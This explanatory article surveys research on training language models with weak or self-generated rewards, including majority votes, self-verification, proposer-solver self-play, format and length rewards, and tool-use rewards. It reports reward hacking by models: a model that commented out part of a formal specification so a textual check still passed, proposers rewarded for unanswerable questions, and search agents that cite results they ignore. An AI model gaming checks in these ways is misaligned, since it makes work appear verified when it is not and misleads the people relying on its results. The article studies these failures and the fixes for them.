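Majority-vote training can also teach a model to ignore its own correct reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions learned to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that three Qwen models declined sharply under majority-vote training.

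### Which voting errors more samples can fix

A majority can be wrong because of bad luck in sampling or because the model really does favor a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these for the case of two possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m samples differs from the model's true preference is at most

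exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ at 0.6, the bound is about 13% for 101 samples and 0.03% for 401. The figures are the same with ρ at 0.4, but the true preference is then the wrong answer, so more samples make the wrong key more certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident correct one.

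This makes TTRL's success puzzling. On MATH-500, the initial model's majority vote was right on 66.4% of problems, yet the trained model's single answers were right on 83.4%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of problems. All the problems in a batch change the same weights, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, unless many problems share the same error, in which case its effects add up.

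To test this, they corrupted the true labels of a batch in two ways and measured how well the direction of each resulting update agreed with the correct one. An agreement of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the agreement at about 1, while flipping the same share according to solution length cut it to 0.29. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips on all five models tested. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

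Training on the true labels still produced a better model. After 20 updates, majority-vote training had raised a Qwen3 model's voting accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on the true labels had raised it to 84.5%. These runs were too short to reach the collapses others report, but Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates were already building up slightly faster than expected by chance.

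### Adding a verifier to the vote

Pan and colleagues designed CoVerRL to filter out wrong majority answers before the model trains on them. One model acts as both solver and verifier. It writes 32 solutions to each problem, then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer. The problem stays in training only if the model approves more than half of those it judged.

The verifier's own labels also come from the vote. The verifier is given equal numbers of solutions with the majority answer and solutions with the least common answer. It earns a reward for approving a majority answer and for rejecting a least common one. When it rejects a solution, the model writes six corrections, which earn a reward if their answers match the majority. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

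| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Part of CoVerRL's lead over TTRL comes from a looser limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Pan and colleagues didn't use this limit for TTRL, which collapsed under it. Without the looser limit, the smallest model trained with CoVerRL averaged 34.4% on first attempts, only 1.3 points above TTRL.

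The verifier improved unevenly. On MATH-500, the 7B model's accuracy at judging its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, well above the 77% or so it would get by approving everything. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 58.8%, still below the 85% or so it would get by rejecting everything, since the model solves only about 15% of those problems on its first attempt. During the smallest model's training, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier filtered out rose from 22% to nearly 50%.

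*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents TTRL-CoCoV, a method in which the verifier's job depends on how strongly the solver's answers agree. The team had found that choosing an answer by verification beat voting by up to about five points when agreement was low, and made almost no difference otherwise.

- **At least 60% agreement:** the majority answer becomes the key and also serves to train the verifier. Correct solutions of unusual length earn a bonus, to keep the solver's approaches varied.
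- **Between 40% and 60%:** the majority answer becomes the key, and the verifier does nothing.
- **Below 40%:** the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the key. If none passes, the solver skips the problem.

Averaged over six benchmarks, this approach scored 42.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.7% for TTRL. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 44.4%, compared with 38.2% for TTRL. Training with the answer key scored higher, at 45.6% for the smaller model and 50.6% for the larger one.

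Most of the gain seems to come from the length bonus. On the five benchmarks used to test the components, the smaller model averaged 42.3% with the full method, 37.0% without the bonus, and 35.8% with neither the bonus nor the verifier.

Both teams also tried freezing the verifier. Li and colleagues' model then scored 9.8% instead of 18.2% on the 2025 AIME. In CoVerRL, the smallest model's first-attempt average fell from 36.9% to 33.4%, almost the same as TTRL's. These results strengthen the case for updating the verifier alongside the solver, but neither frozen verifier had been trained to verify, and Tango's had almost no such training.

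### Can a model check what it can't solve?

Pan and colleagues raise the objection that all self-verification seems circular, because it relies on a model to judge solutions that it couldn't have produced. If judging a solution always required solving the problem, a verifier would fail on the problems the solver can't solve, which are the ones where verification is needed.

The objection is wrong in its strict form. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier had as many parameters as the solver and no access to reference solutions at test time, yet it helped the solver with problems the solver had failed 32 times. Checking can also be a different task from solving. Li and colleagues, for example, instruct their verifier to put a proposed answer back into the problem and look for a contradiction.

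A verifier may not need to solve a problem correctly to reject a wrong answer, as one of CoVerRL's examples shows. The problem asks for the angle between two lines. The solver gets a sign wrong, calculates an angle of about 114.8°, and then answers 120°. The verifier copies the sign error, so it couldn't have found the correct answer, 90°, by this route. It still rejects the solution because the cosine of 120° doesn't match the solver's calculation.

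Learning to check may even come before learning to solve. Chen and colleagues found that training models to judge solutions made them better at producing solutions, though the training relied on an answer key to determine which judgements were right.

The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a verifier trained on majority votes is rewarded for approving a wrong majority. It can learn to reject a wrong majority only by applying what it learned from problems where the majority was right. That can work for a slip in arithmetic or an answer that contradicts the working, such as the 0 grams of sucrose. But the verifier gains no reason to reject a false formula that the model uses in every problem. DeepSeek's experts and Wu and Raghunathan's reference solutions can expose such an error because they don't come from the model that makes it.

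## What do format, length and tool-use checks catch when a model writes its own problems?

Most of the methods so far depend on problems that people wrote or collected, and a solver can run out of these. In proposer-solver self-play, a model called the proposer, or the challenger in some papers, writes the problems too, and the solver attempts each one several times. A single model often does both jobs. The proposer usually gets a higher reward when the solver struggles, so that the problems get harder as the solver improves.

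A solver fails on broken problems as well as hard ones. No person has looked at the problems, so an automatic check has to tell the two apart. Many systems start with surface checks on a problem's form or on the steps the proposer took to write it.

### A reward for questions with the wrong answer

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, trained models to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The proposer received an answer from a list of 50,000 and had to write a question that led to it. Given "Castle Drogo", for example, it looked up the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then a garden at Hestercombe House that Lutyens created with Gertrude Jekyll. It then asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll.

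The solver sees only the question and makes five attempts, each with up to ten rounds of searching. A language model judges whether each answer means the same as the given one, and the attempt earns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The proposer earns 1 minus the average of the five rewards. The two roles therefore pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min_u max_v E[r(A(ρ), a*)]

Here a* is the given answer, ρ is the solver's attempt, A(ρ) is the answer that attempt reaches, and r is the judge's verdict. Training adjusts the solver's behavior v to raise the average verdict and the proposer's behavior u to lower it.

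If the solver answers "Castle Drogo" in three of its five attempts, the proposer earns 0.4. Suppose the proposer had instead asked, "Which garden designer worked with Edwin Lutyens at Hestercombe House?" The solver would probably answer "Gertrude Jekyll" every time. That is correct, but the answer in the key is still "Castle Drogo", so every attempt earns 0 and the proposer earns 1. The solver learns nothing, because all five attempts get the same reward. Without further checks, the proposer would earn the most by writing questions that don't match the answers in the key.

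### What the surface checks reject

Lu and colleagues discard a question if it fails any of five surface checks. The table shows what each can and can't catch, using invented examples for the answer "Castle Drogo".

| Requirement | What it rejects | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The question is between the required tags | A response with no marked question | A marked question that has a different answer |
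| The question isn't empty | Tags with nothing between them | Words that don't form a question |
| The proposer searched at least once | A question written from memory | A question that ignores the search results |
| The question isn't too short | "Castle?" | A long question with many correct answers |
| The question doesn't contain the answer | "Who designed Castle Drogo?" | A question that gives the answer away in other words |

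The question about the garden designer passes all five checks. "Which listed building in Devon dates from the early twentieth century?" also passes, even though it has many correct answers besides Castle Drogo.

The checks are still useful because the program must find a question in the response before it can give it to the solver, and removing obvious failures early saves computation. But only the last check compares the question with its answer, and it looks only for shared text. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "Roger (alien)", a character in the cartoon *American Dad!*. A program that searched for exactly that text would accept a question that named Roger without "(alien)".

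The paper also includes a real example of a flawed question. Given the answer "Otis Williams", the proposer wrote "Temptations singer", which evidently passed the length check. The Temptations have had many singers, and the solver answered "David Ruffin" in one attempt and "Otis Williams" in another. Both are correct, but only Williams matches the key. If one attempt in five named Williams, the proposer would get a reward of 0.8. Lu and colleagues use a form of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the attempt naming Williams would get an advantage of +0.8 and the others −0.2. The solver would learn to prefer one correct answer over other correct ones.

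### An open-book test

Lu and colleagues added a second filter to catch questions that don't match their answers. They give the documents that the proposer found to a solver that isn't allowed to search. The question stays in training only if this solver reaches the given answer. The question about the garden designer fails because the documents point to Jekyll.

Only the questions are produced without supervision, although the paper describes its method as needing none. The 50,000 answers come from the training sets of public question-answering collections. By default, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters takes the open-book test, whichever model is being trained, so a larger model often determines which questions are valid.

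Passing the test shows that the proposer's documents lead to the given answer, but not that the answer is the only one. Lu and colleagues describe a proposer that has found five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A solver with those five documents can compare the birth dates and give the expected name, but a solver with all of Wikipedia can't know which five people the question refers to.

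Their remedy is to mix in unrelated documents from other questions in the same batch, which the proposer can't predict. If one of them describes someone born earlier, the open-book solver may give that person's name, and the question fails. This makes the trick unreliable but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the four extra documents are all biographies, and each of the nine people is equally likely to be the earliest-born. The original answer would still be right, and the question would pass, about 56% of the time (5/9). Even more questions would pass if some of the extra documents weren't about people. The remedy is weaker still against "Temptations singer", since four random documents are unlikely to mention another member of the group.

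### How much the open-book test helped

Lu and colleagues measured how this test affected a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

| Training | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-play without the open-book test | 49.5% | 36.7% |
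| With the test, no unrelated documents | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With the test, one unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| With the test, four unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With the test, seven unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Lu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the surface checks on in the run without the open-book test. Their list of settings has a separate switch for that test, which suggests that they turned off nothing else. If so, self-play with only surface checks raised accuracy by just 1.3 points on general questions and 0.2 on multi-hop ones, compared with 11.8 and 5.1 for the full method. If the surface checks were off as well, the run doesn't show what they can do by themselves. No run removes the surface checks while keeping the open-book test, so their separate contribution is unknown.

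The open-book test clearly helped on general questions, where accuracy rose by 9 points even without unrelated documents. The multi-hop results are less certain. Accuracy rose and fell as the number of unrelated documents increased, and with seven it was lower than without the test. One of the four multi-hop benchmarks also has only 125 questions. The advantage of using four documents may therefore be partly chance.

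The share of questions that passed the filters rose from nearly zero to about half during training. The proposer received zero reward for a rejected question. When Lu and colleagues instead gave it a reward of -0.1 for each rejection, it almost stopped writing valid questions.

### Training one role at a time

Lu and colleagues also trained the same model in only one of its roles. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the untrained model scored 41.5%. Training only the solver raised this to 44.2%, training only the proposer to 41.7%, and training both to 49.5%. (This last figure matches the general-question score without the open-book test only by coincidence.)

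When only the solver was trained, it soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions. Its accuracy on two of the tracked benchmarks rose and then fell, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training only the proposer had mixed effects. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a general set, rose from 44.2% to 52.4%, perhaps because writing questions gave the model practice at searching. But accuracy on Bamboogle, a multi-hop set, fell from 51.2% to 32.0%.

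When both roles were trained, the solver's success rate during training rose and later dipped slightly, while its benchmark scores kept improving. This is consistent with the proposer writing harder questions. It is better evidence for updating both roles than Tango's toy task was, though it concerns a model that writes problems rather than one that judges solutions. The gains were smaller, only about two points each, for three models that other teams had already trained to search.

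### Where else the answer can come from

In *Search Self-play*, the proposer starts with an answer and writes a question for it. If the proposer writes the question first, the answer has to come from somewhere else. The proposer could supply it, but *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no inherent reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's, since both usually start as the same model. For some types of problem, it uses the solver's majority answer instead. R-Zero (2025), another self-play method, also relies on majority votes. A vote always produces an answer, even if the question has several correct ones, so for "Temptations singer" the most common guess would become the answer key.

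In *WIST* (2026), the proposer reads a web document that the solver can't see and writes a question and an answer from it. A rule-based validator discards questions that are malformed or can't be checked, and a program then compares the solver's answers with the proposer's. The document gives some reason to trust the proposer's answer. But if the proposer misreads it, a check on form won't reveal the mistake, and training will penalise the solver for a correct answer.

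Absolute Zero (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks based on code, where running a program can determine the answer. If the question is what a program returns for a certain input, running it on that input gives the correct answer, though the program may be a pointless exercise.

### Questions that only look difficult

A question can have one correct answer and still be much easier than intended. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, wanted questions that require evidence from several documents. Their proposer starts from a document in a collection of about 15 million, explores related ones, and writes a question and an answer. Four filters then examine the result:

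- **Tool use:** the proposer must have made enough searches and opened enough documents.
- **Format:** the output must contain a question, an answer and a chain of at least two pieces of evidence.
- **Validity:** a frozen copy of the original model must judge that the question is valid, the evidence supports the answer, and the chain is logical.
- **Need for tools:** the frozen model must be unable to answer the question without searching.

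The tool-use and format filters check that the proposer visited several documents and listed several facts, but not that the question depends on them. For example, a proposer could follow links from Hestercombe House to Lutyens to Castle Drogo, and then ask which castle near Drewsteignton was the last to be built in England. The encyclopedia article on Castle Drogo is enough to answer this. Tan and colleagues call such questions pseudo multi-hop.

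They tested two remedies. One was to make the proposer build its chain of evidence step by step and write a question that needs the whole chain. The other was to train the proposer with their full method as well. Each version wrote 10,000 questions, and another language model, GLM-5, sorted them into three groups.

| Proposer | Needs several documents | Needs one lookup | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
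| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, builds a chain | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained, builds a chain | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, questions that needed only one lookup were more common than invalid ones. The table covers everything the proposers wrote, so it doesn't show how many bad questions get past the filters.

The number of searches the proposer makes while writing a question doesn't measure how many are needed to answer it. Tan and colleagues therefore also count the different searches in each of the solver's successful attempts and take the lowest count. If one attempt succeeds after two different searches and another after twelve, the number is two. This number settled at two or three when they rewarded the proposer according to the solver's success rate, but stayed between eight and ten when they rewarded it according to the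 number itself.

All the training runs used the same filters, but their results differed considerably. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a model with 9 billion parameters improved from 30.1% to 45.2% with ordinary self-play. Adding only the chain of evidence raised the score to 53.3%, and the full method, which also discourages opening too many documents, reached 60.2%. So the questions a proposer writes can pass the filters and still vary a lot in quality.

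### When the question is a formal specification

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions without a separate answer key. The proposer writes a formal specification of what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program in Rust, along with hints for a proof. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

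A specification determines which programs are correct, whereas a question in *Search Self-play* can be paired with the wrong answer. If a specification's requirements contradict each other for a permitted input, no program can satisfy them, so no attempt passes and the solver never trains on that specification.

A surface check is much safer in this setting. Before the solver starts, a version of Verus that ignores the program's body checks that each specification is well-formed. Only 47.7% of the proposer's distinct specifications passed. When Wilf and colleagues removed this check, the solver's attempts took 2.1 times as much computation, but the results didn't change, because no program can pass with a malformed specification. The check on the solver's programs mattered far more. Training on every program, whether or not Verus accepted it, cut the success rate on the Dafny2Verus benchmark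 from 65.6% to 31.8%.

Programs that Verus accepts can be trusted, but it can still reject a correct program if it can't find a proof. A surface check makes the opposite error and accepts incorrect programs. Because Verus's rejections may be wrong, Wilf and colleagues train the solver only to imitate programs that pass. GRPO would also train the solver against rejected programs, including correct ones that Verus couldn't prove.

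Verus also can't determine whether a specification is worth solving. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order, but doesn't require it to contain the numbers from the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The proof would be valid, but the solver would learn nothing about sorting.

In this method, the proposer earns no reward, so it has no incentive to write bad specifications. Wilf and colleagues show it earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded on them, and ask for new ones of a chosen difficulty. This controls difficulty only loosely. The solver's average success rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

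### Rewarding a proposer that can't profit from broken problems

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) also uses Verus but does reward the proposer. The solver makes eight attempts at each specification, and the proposer earns 1 if exactly one succeeds and 0 otherwise. In *Search Self-play*, a question that the solver never answers earns the most, so the filters have to remove every broken one. In *ANCORA*, an impossible specification earns nothing even if it passes the filters. The drawback is that a good specification also earns nothing if the solver can't meet it yet.

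Yang filters out specifications that are badly formatted, don't compile, or have requirements too weak to mean anything. A specification can become a starting point for later ones only if it is new and the solver has satisfied it at least once. After the solver learned from earlier accepted outputs and then trained in both roles, it reached 81.5% on Dafny2Verus. With the same prompt format as Wilf and colleagues, it scored 74.3%, compared with 65.6% for their model. Both teams used the benchmark's own specifications as starting points for training, and Yang's result comes from a single run.

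Filters can keep bad specifications out of training, but they can't make the proposer write good ones. In two of Yang's other runs, which chose starting points differently, the share of valid specifications eventually fell below 10%. More than 89% of the rejected outputs either lacked the clause that states what the program must guarantee or included the program itself. Surface checks can easily spot both faults, and they rejected these outputs correctly, but this left the solver with almost nothing to practise on.

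Yang also trained each role alone. When only the solver learned, its progress levelled off by step 300, and at step 499 it was 14.4 points behind the full method. When only the proposer learned, its specifications became trivial or impossible, and the model ended up worse at solving than when it started. Each result comes from one run, but both agree with the results of Lu and colleagues.

### A requirement hidden in a comment

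In a separate experiment with no proposer, Yang found that a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and Verus tasks got around Verus's guarantee. A textual check was supposed to ensure that the model's output still included the required specification, but the model learned to turn part of the specification into a comment. The output passed the check because the words were still in the file, but Verus ignores comments, so it had less to prove.

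Suppose a specification requires a program's output to be sorted and to contain the same numbers as its input. If the solver turns the second requirement into a comment, a program that returns an empty list can pass. Verus correctly accepts this program because it meets the remaining requirement. The textual check misses the change because it only tests whether the requirement's words are present, and they still appear in the comment.

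Yang fixed this by restoring the original specification before compiling the program, so the solver could no longer change what Verus had to prove. In a new run with this fix, the model again improved on the Verus tasks, and its mathematics performance stayed the same or improved.

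## What does a model learn when format, length or tool use is itself rewarded?

Surface checks can be used to reward a model as well as to filter questions. When they supply the reward, training makes the checked feature more common, whether or not it is related to correctness. In some experiments the models also got many more answers right, although the reward did not depend on the answer.

### Mathematics without the answer key

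Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics problems using two rewards that ignore the key. The format reward R_f is 1 if the response puts its final answer in a box and the box contains valid mathematics, and 0 otherwise. A box containing 3/2 passes, while an empty box or one containing "x +* 2" fails. The length reward R_l depends on x, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and on p, the preferred fraction, which is normally 0.5:

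R_l = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

R_l = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

A response in the right format earns R_f + R_l. Any other response earns R_l if that is negative, and otherwise nothing.

| Length (share of maximum) | R_l | Total with a valid box | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

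For the problem about Beth's cookies, a boxed 5 gets the same reward as a boxed 6 if the two solutions are equally long. The solution "4 + 2 = 6" gets a lower reward than a full derivation only because it is shorter.

The next table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of problems from the 2023 AMC, another competition.

| Model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | True answers |
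|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B (Mathstral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |

The 7B Qwen model averaged 3.8 points higher when rewarded for format and length than when rewarded for matching the true answers. This lead is fragile, because each model gave only one answer per problem and more than half of the lead comes from AIME, where the scores were 10 and 8 correct out of 30. Oat-Zero, which another team trained with true answers, averaged 60.0% in the same evaluation, so rewarding true answers can produce better results than it did in this comparison.

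For about the first 15 updates, the 7B model's accuracy rose almost equally fast with the format reward and with true answers, and about 85% of the total gain came in this phase. The format-only model then levelled off and had barely improved further after 100 updates. With the length reward added, responses shortened for 30 updates and then grew by 14% on average, while accuracy rose by another 10.5%.

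Accuracy depends on the shape of the length reward. When Xin and colleagues instead tried a reward that rose steadily with length, added to a reward for correct answers, 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by update 54, and accuracy fell. Setting p to 0.1 made responses shrink until accuracy declined. Even under the default reward, the model can pad its responses. On one problem about dog walkers, it derived x = 0, which the question rules out, then offered to "solve it step by step again" and repeated the same lines. Measurements of repeated text on MATH-500 suggest that such repetition didn't become common.

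Part of the early gain may come from answers that the grader could now read. In a separate test on MATH-500, training on format alone raised the share of responses in a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. These increases are almost equal, so formatting would explain nearly all of the gain if most of the newly readable answers were already right. It wouldn't explain why training with true answers led to more correct answers (74.0%) despite slightly fewer responses in a valid format (95.0%).

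### Random rewards and a habit of writing Python

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, a different team from DeepSeek's, weakened the reward further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, and measured its improvement after 300 updates:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
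| Chance, with a 50% probability | 21.4 points |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 points |

The wrong answers were the model's own majority answers, so many of them may have been close to the right ones. That can't explain the results with random rewards, which don't depend on the response.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote Python code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in words alone. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for solutions in words alone, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) All the rewards made code more common at first.

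After 150 updates with the format reward, the model had switched from words to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.7% to 78.3%. These problems supplied 83 of its 110 additional correct answers. Those 110 answers amounted to an overall gain of 22 points, some of which the model lost by update 300. When the team gave the format reward only to responses without the word "python", the model no longer improved.

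The same rewards had different effects on models with different habits. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and format rewards. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions without code. The format reward alone made this model worse, but combining it with the ban on Python raised its score by 8.9 points.

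Xin and colleagues did find an improvement on Llama and Mistral models, but their versions had received extra training in mathematics, whereas the Llama models in *Spurious Rewards* were general ones. Both results fit the view that a surface reward helps only if the model has already learned useful ways of solving mathematical problems.

### How can a random reward change anything?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push each response up as much as down on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, upsets this balance. If the limit is 20%, it never stops an upward push on a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% rise would take the probability above 1, but it does stop a downward push at 0.72. Over many random pushes, the model drifts towards the tokens it already prefers. For Qwen2.5-Math,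 these include the opening lines of a Python solution.

Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance. Xin and colleagues' gains don't depend on clipping in the same way, since the 7B model still averaged 55.0% when they switched clipping off.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Gupta and Joshi describe two competing accounts. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account and attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. The second account is that clipping is too weak to produce the gains and that strong models of any family can benefit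 from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

### Eliciting ability or teaching it

All three explanations involve something the model had before training, whether a habit, a memory or a general strength, and none involves learning mathematics from the reward. This is hard to avoid with surface rewards, because a reward that treats 5 and 6 alike gives no information about which is right. Accuracy can rise only if correct solutions already tend to have the form that training favors. The model can still learn a new habit, such as boxing its answer or working at greater length, and this can help a lot if it already had abilities that its earlier answers didn't reflect.

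Xin and colleagues extend this conclusion to reinforcement learning in general, arguing that it mostly activates existing knowledge even when the reward uses true answers. Their main evidence is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On MATH-500, this was 94.0% before training and between 94.0% and 94.4% after, whichever reward they used. But a score that starts at 94% has little room to rise. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within 64 attempts, the models trained on surface rewards solved 20, and the model trained on true answers solved 22. These counts are too small to confirm or refute their claim.

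*Spurious Rewards* has better evidence that rewarding true answers adds something. Doing so still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses containing Python earned no reward. When the model was rewarded for true answers, its use of code also rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in words improved. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, true answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Xin and colleagues' results on newer problems are less consistent. Rewarding format and length produced 7 correct answers on the 2025 AIME, compared with 5 for true answers, but scored only 10% on LiveMathBench, compared with 15%.

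### Well-formed calls and correct calls

A tool call can be well-formed without being correct, and the model can ignore the result of a correct call. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, reward the first two properties separately. The format reward is 1 if the response has all the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compares the model's calls with reference calls, which serve as an answer key:

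R_correct = 6 × (match score / maximum score) − 3

The match score has three parts: the overlap between the two sets of tool names, the overlap between parameter names for each call, and one point for each matching parameter value. Suppose a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Exeter, and the reference is a call to a weather tool with the city "Exeter" and the day "tomorrow". The maximum score is 4, with 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values.

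| The model's call | Match score | R_correct | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, Exeter, tomorrow | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Weather, Exeter, today | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weather, Exeter, no day | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Flights, destination Exeter | 0 | −3 | −2 |

With this partial credit, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 19.4% to 46.2% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. It reached 36.7% when only an exact match of the whole set of calls earned credit for correctness.

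Giving more weight to surface features hurt performance. When Qian and colleagues shrank the correctness reward to between −1 and 1, so that its maximum equalled the format reward's, the small model's score fell to 39.5%. The model still called a tool whenever a relevant one was available, but when no tool was relevant, it recognised this only 16.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% under the original weighting. It had apparently become more willing to call tools but no better at deciding when to use them.

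Rewarding longer reasoning, with a bonus that grew until the reasoning reached a target length of 512, was worse still. The small model's reasoning got longer, but its score fell to 33.2% and it recognised irrelevant tools only 4.5% of the time. A 3B Qwen model lost about 4 points, while a 3B Llama model gained slightly. So longer reasoning doesn't reliably help, even though it accompanied higher accuracy in Xin and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

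### When a model writes its own tool tasks

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, use similar rewards in self-play, with no reference calls from outside. A proposer writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call. Its reward has three parts:

- **Format** gives a point each for having the required tags, a readable list of tools and a readable call.
- **Validity** checks that the called tool is on the list, that the call includes every required parameter, and that its values appear in the request.
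- **Curriculum** combines difficulty with the solver's own rating, from 1 to 5, of whether the task makes sense.

The difficulty score is highest when the solver's calls match the proposer's about half the time, falls gradually on either side, and is zero if none match. The solver earns a format reward plus partial credit for the tool's name, its parameter names and their values, as in ToolRL.

The validity checks cover more than tags and layout, but they can't establish that the call answers the request. For example, the proposer might write, "I'm travelling from Exeter to Bristol tomorrow. What will the weather be like when I arrive?" and give a call for the weather in Exeter. The call would pass because the tool exists, the parameters are complete, and "Exeter" appears in the request. If the solver always asks for Bristol, the task gets no difficulty reward. If the ambiguity misleads the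 solver half the time, the task gets the full difficulty reward, and only the solver's own rating could lower the curriculum reward. Acikgoz and colleagues later filter out tasks on which the solver's calls don't consistently agree with the proposer's, which would remove some of these faulty tasks.

The method improved on the untrained model by 92.5% in relative terms and beat models trained on human-supervised data. But the solver's reward covers nothing after the tool call, so it gives no direct credit for using what the tool returns.

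### Searching without using the results

When a program runs code for the model, a wrong value or an error message is usually easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether a search result influenced an answer. A model that remembers who designed Castle Drogo can search for it, ignore the results and answer "Edwin Lutyens". The common reward for search agents, λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer, gives that response full marks.

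Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking and describe two symptoms. An agent may settle on one tool, or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. Its reasoning may also not depend on what the tool returns, so changing the results leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers observed the first symptom in DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent, whose choice of tools steadily narrowed during training.

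Their remedy gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each search, the agent must declare whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it relies on. It earns +1 if the declaration is readable and consistent and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. This is another surface check, because an agent can still earn the reward by citing a real passage it didn't use.

Ma and colleagues therefore add a reward that tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. When the agent has called the evidence helpful, the system damages that evidence and measures the probability of a "yes" again. The reward is q − q′, where q and q′ are the probabilities before and after the damage. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6, and an agent that would have said "yes" regardless gets nothing. This is much closer to testing whether the agent uses the evidence, though it tests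 the agent's verdict on the evidence and not its answer. A further reward covers whether the final answer agrees with the cited evidence. With the full method, the variety of tools the agent used stabilized instead of collapsing.

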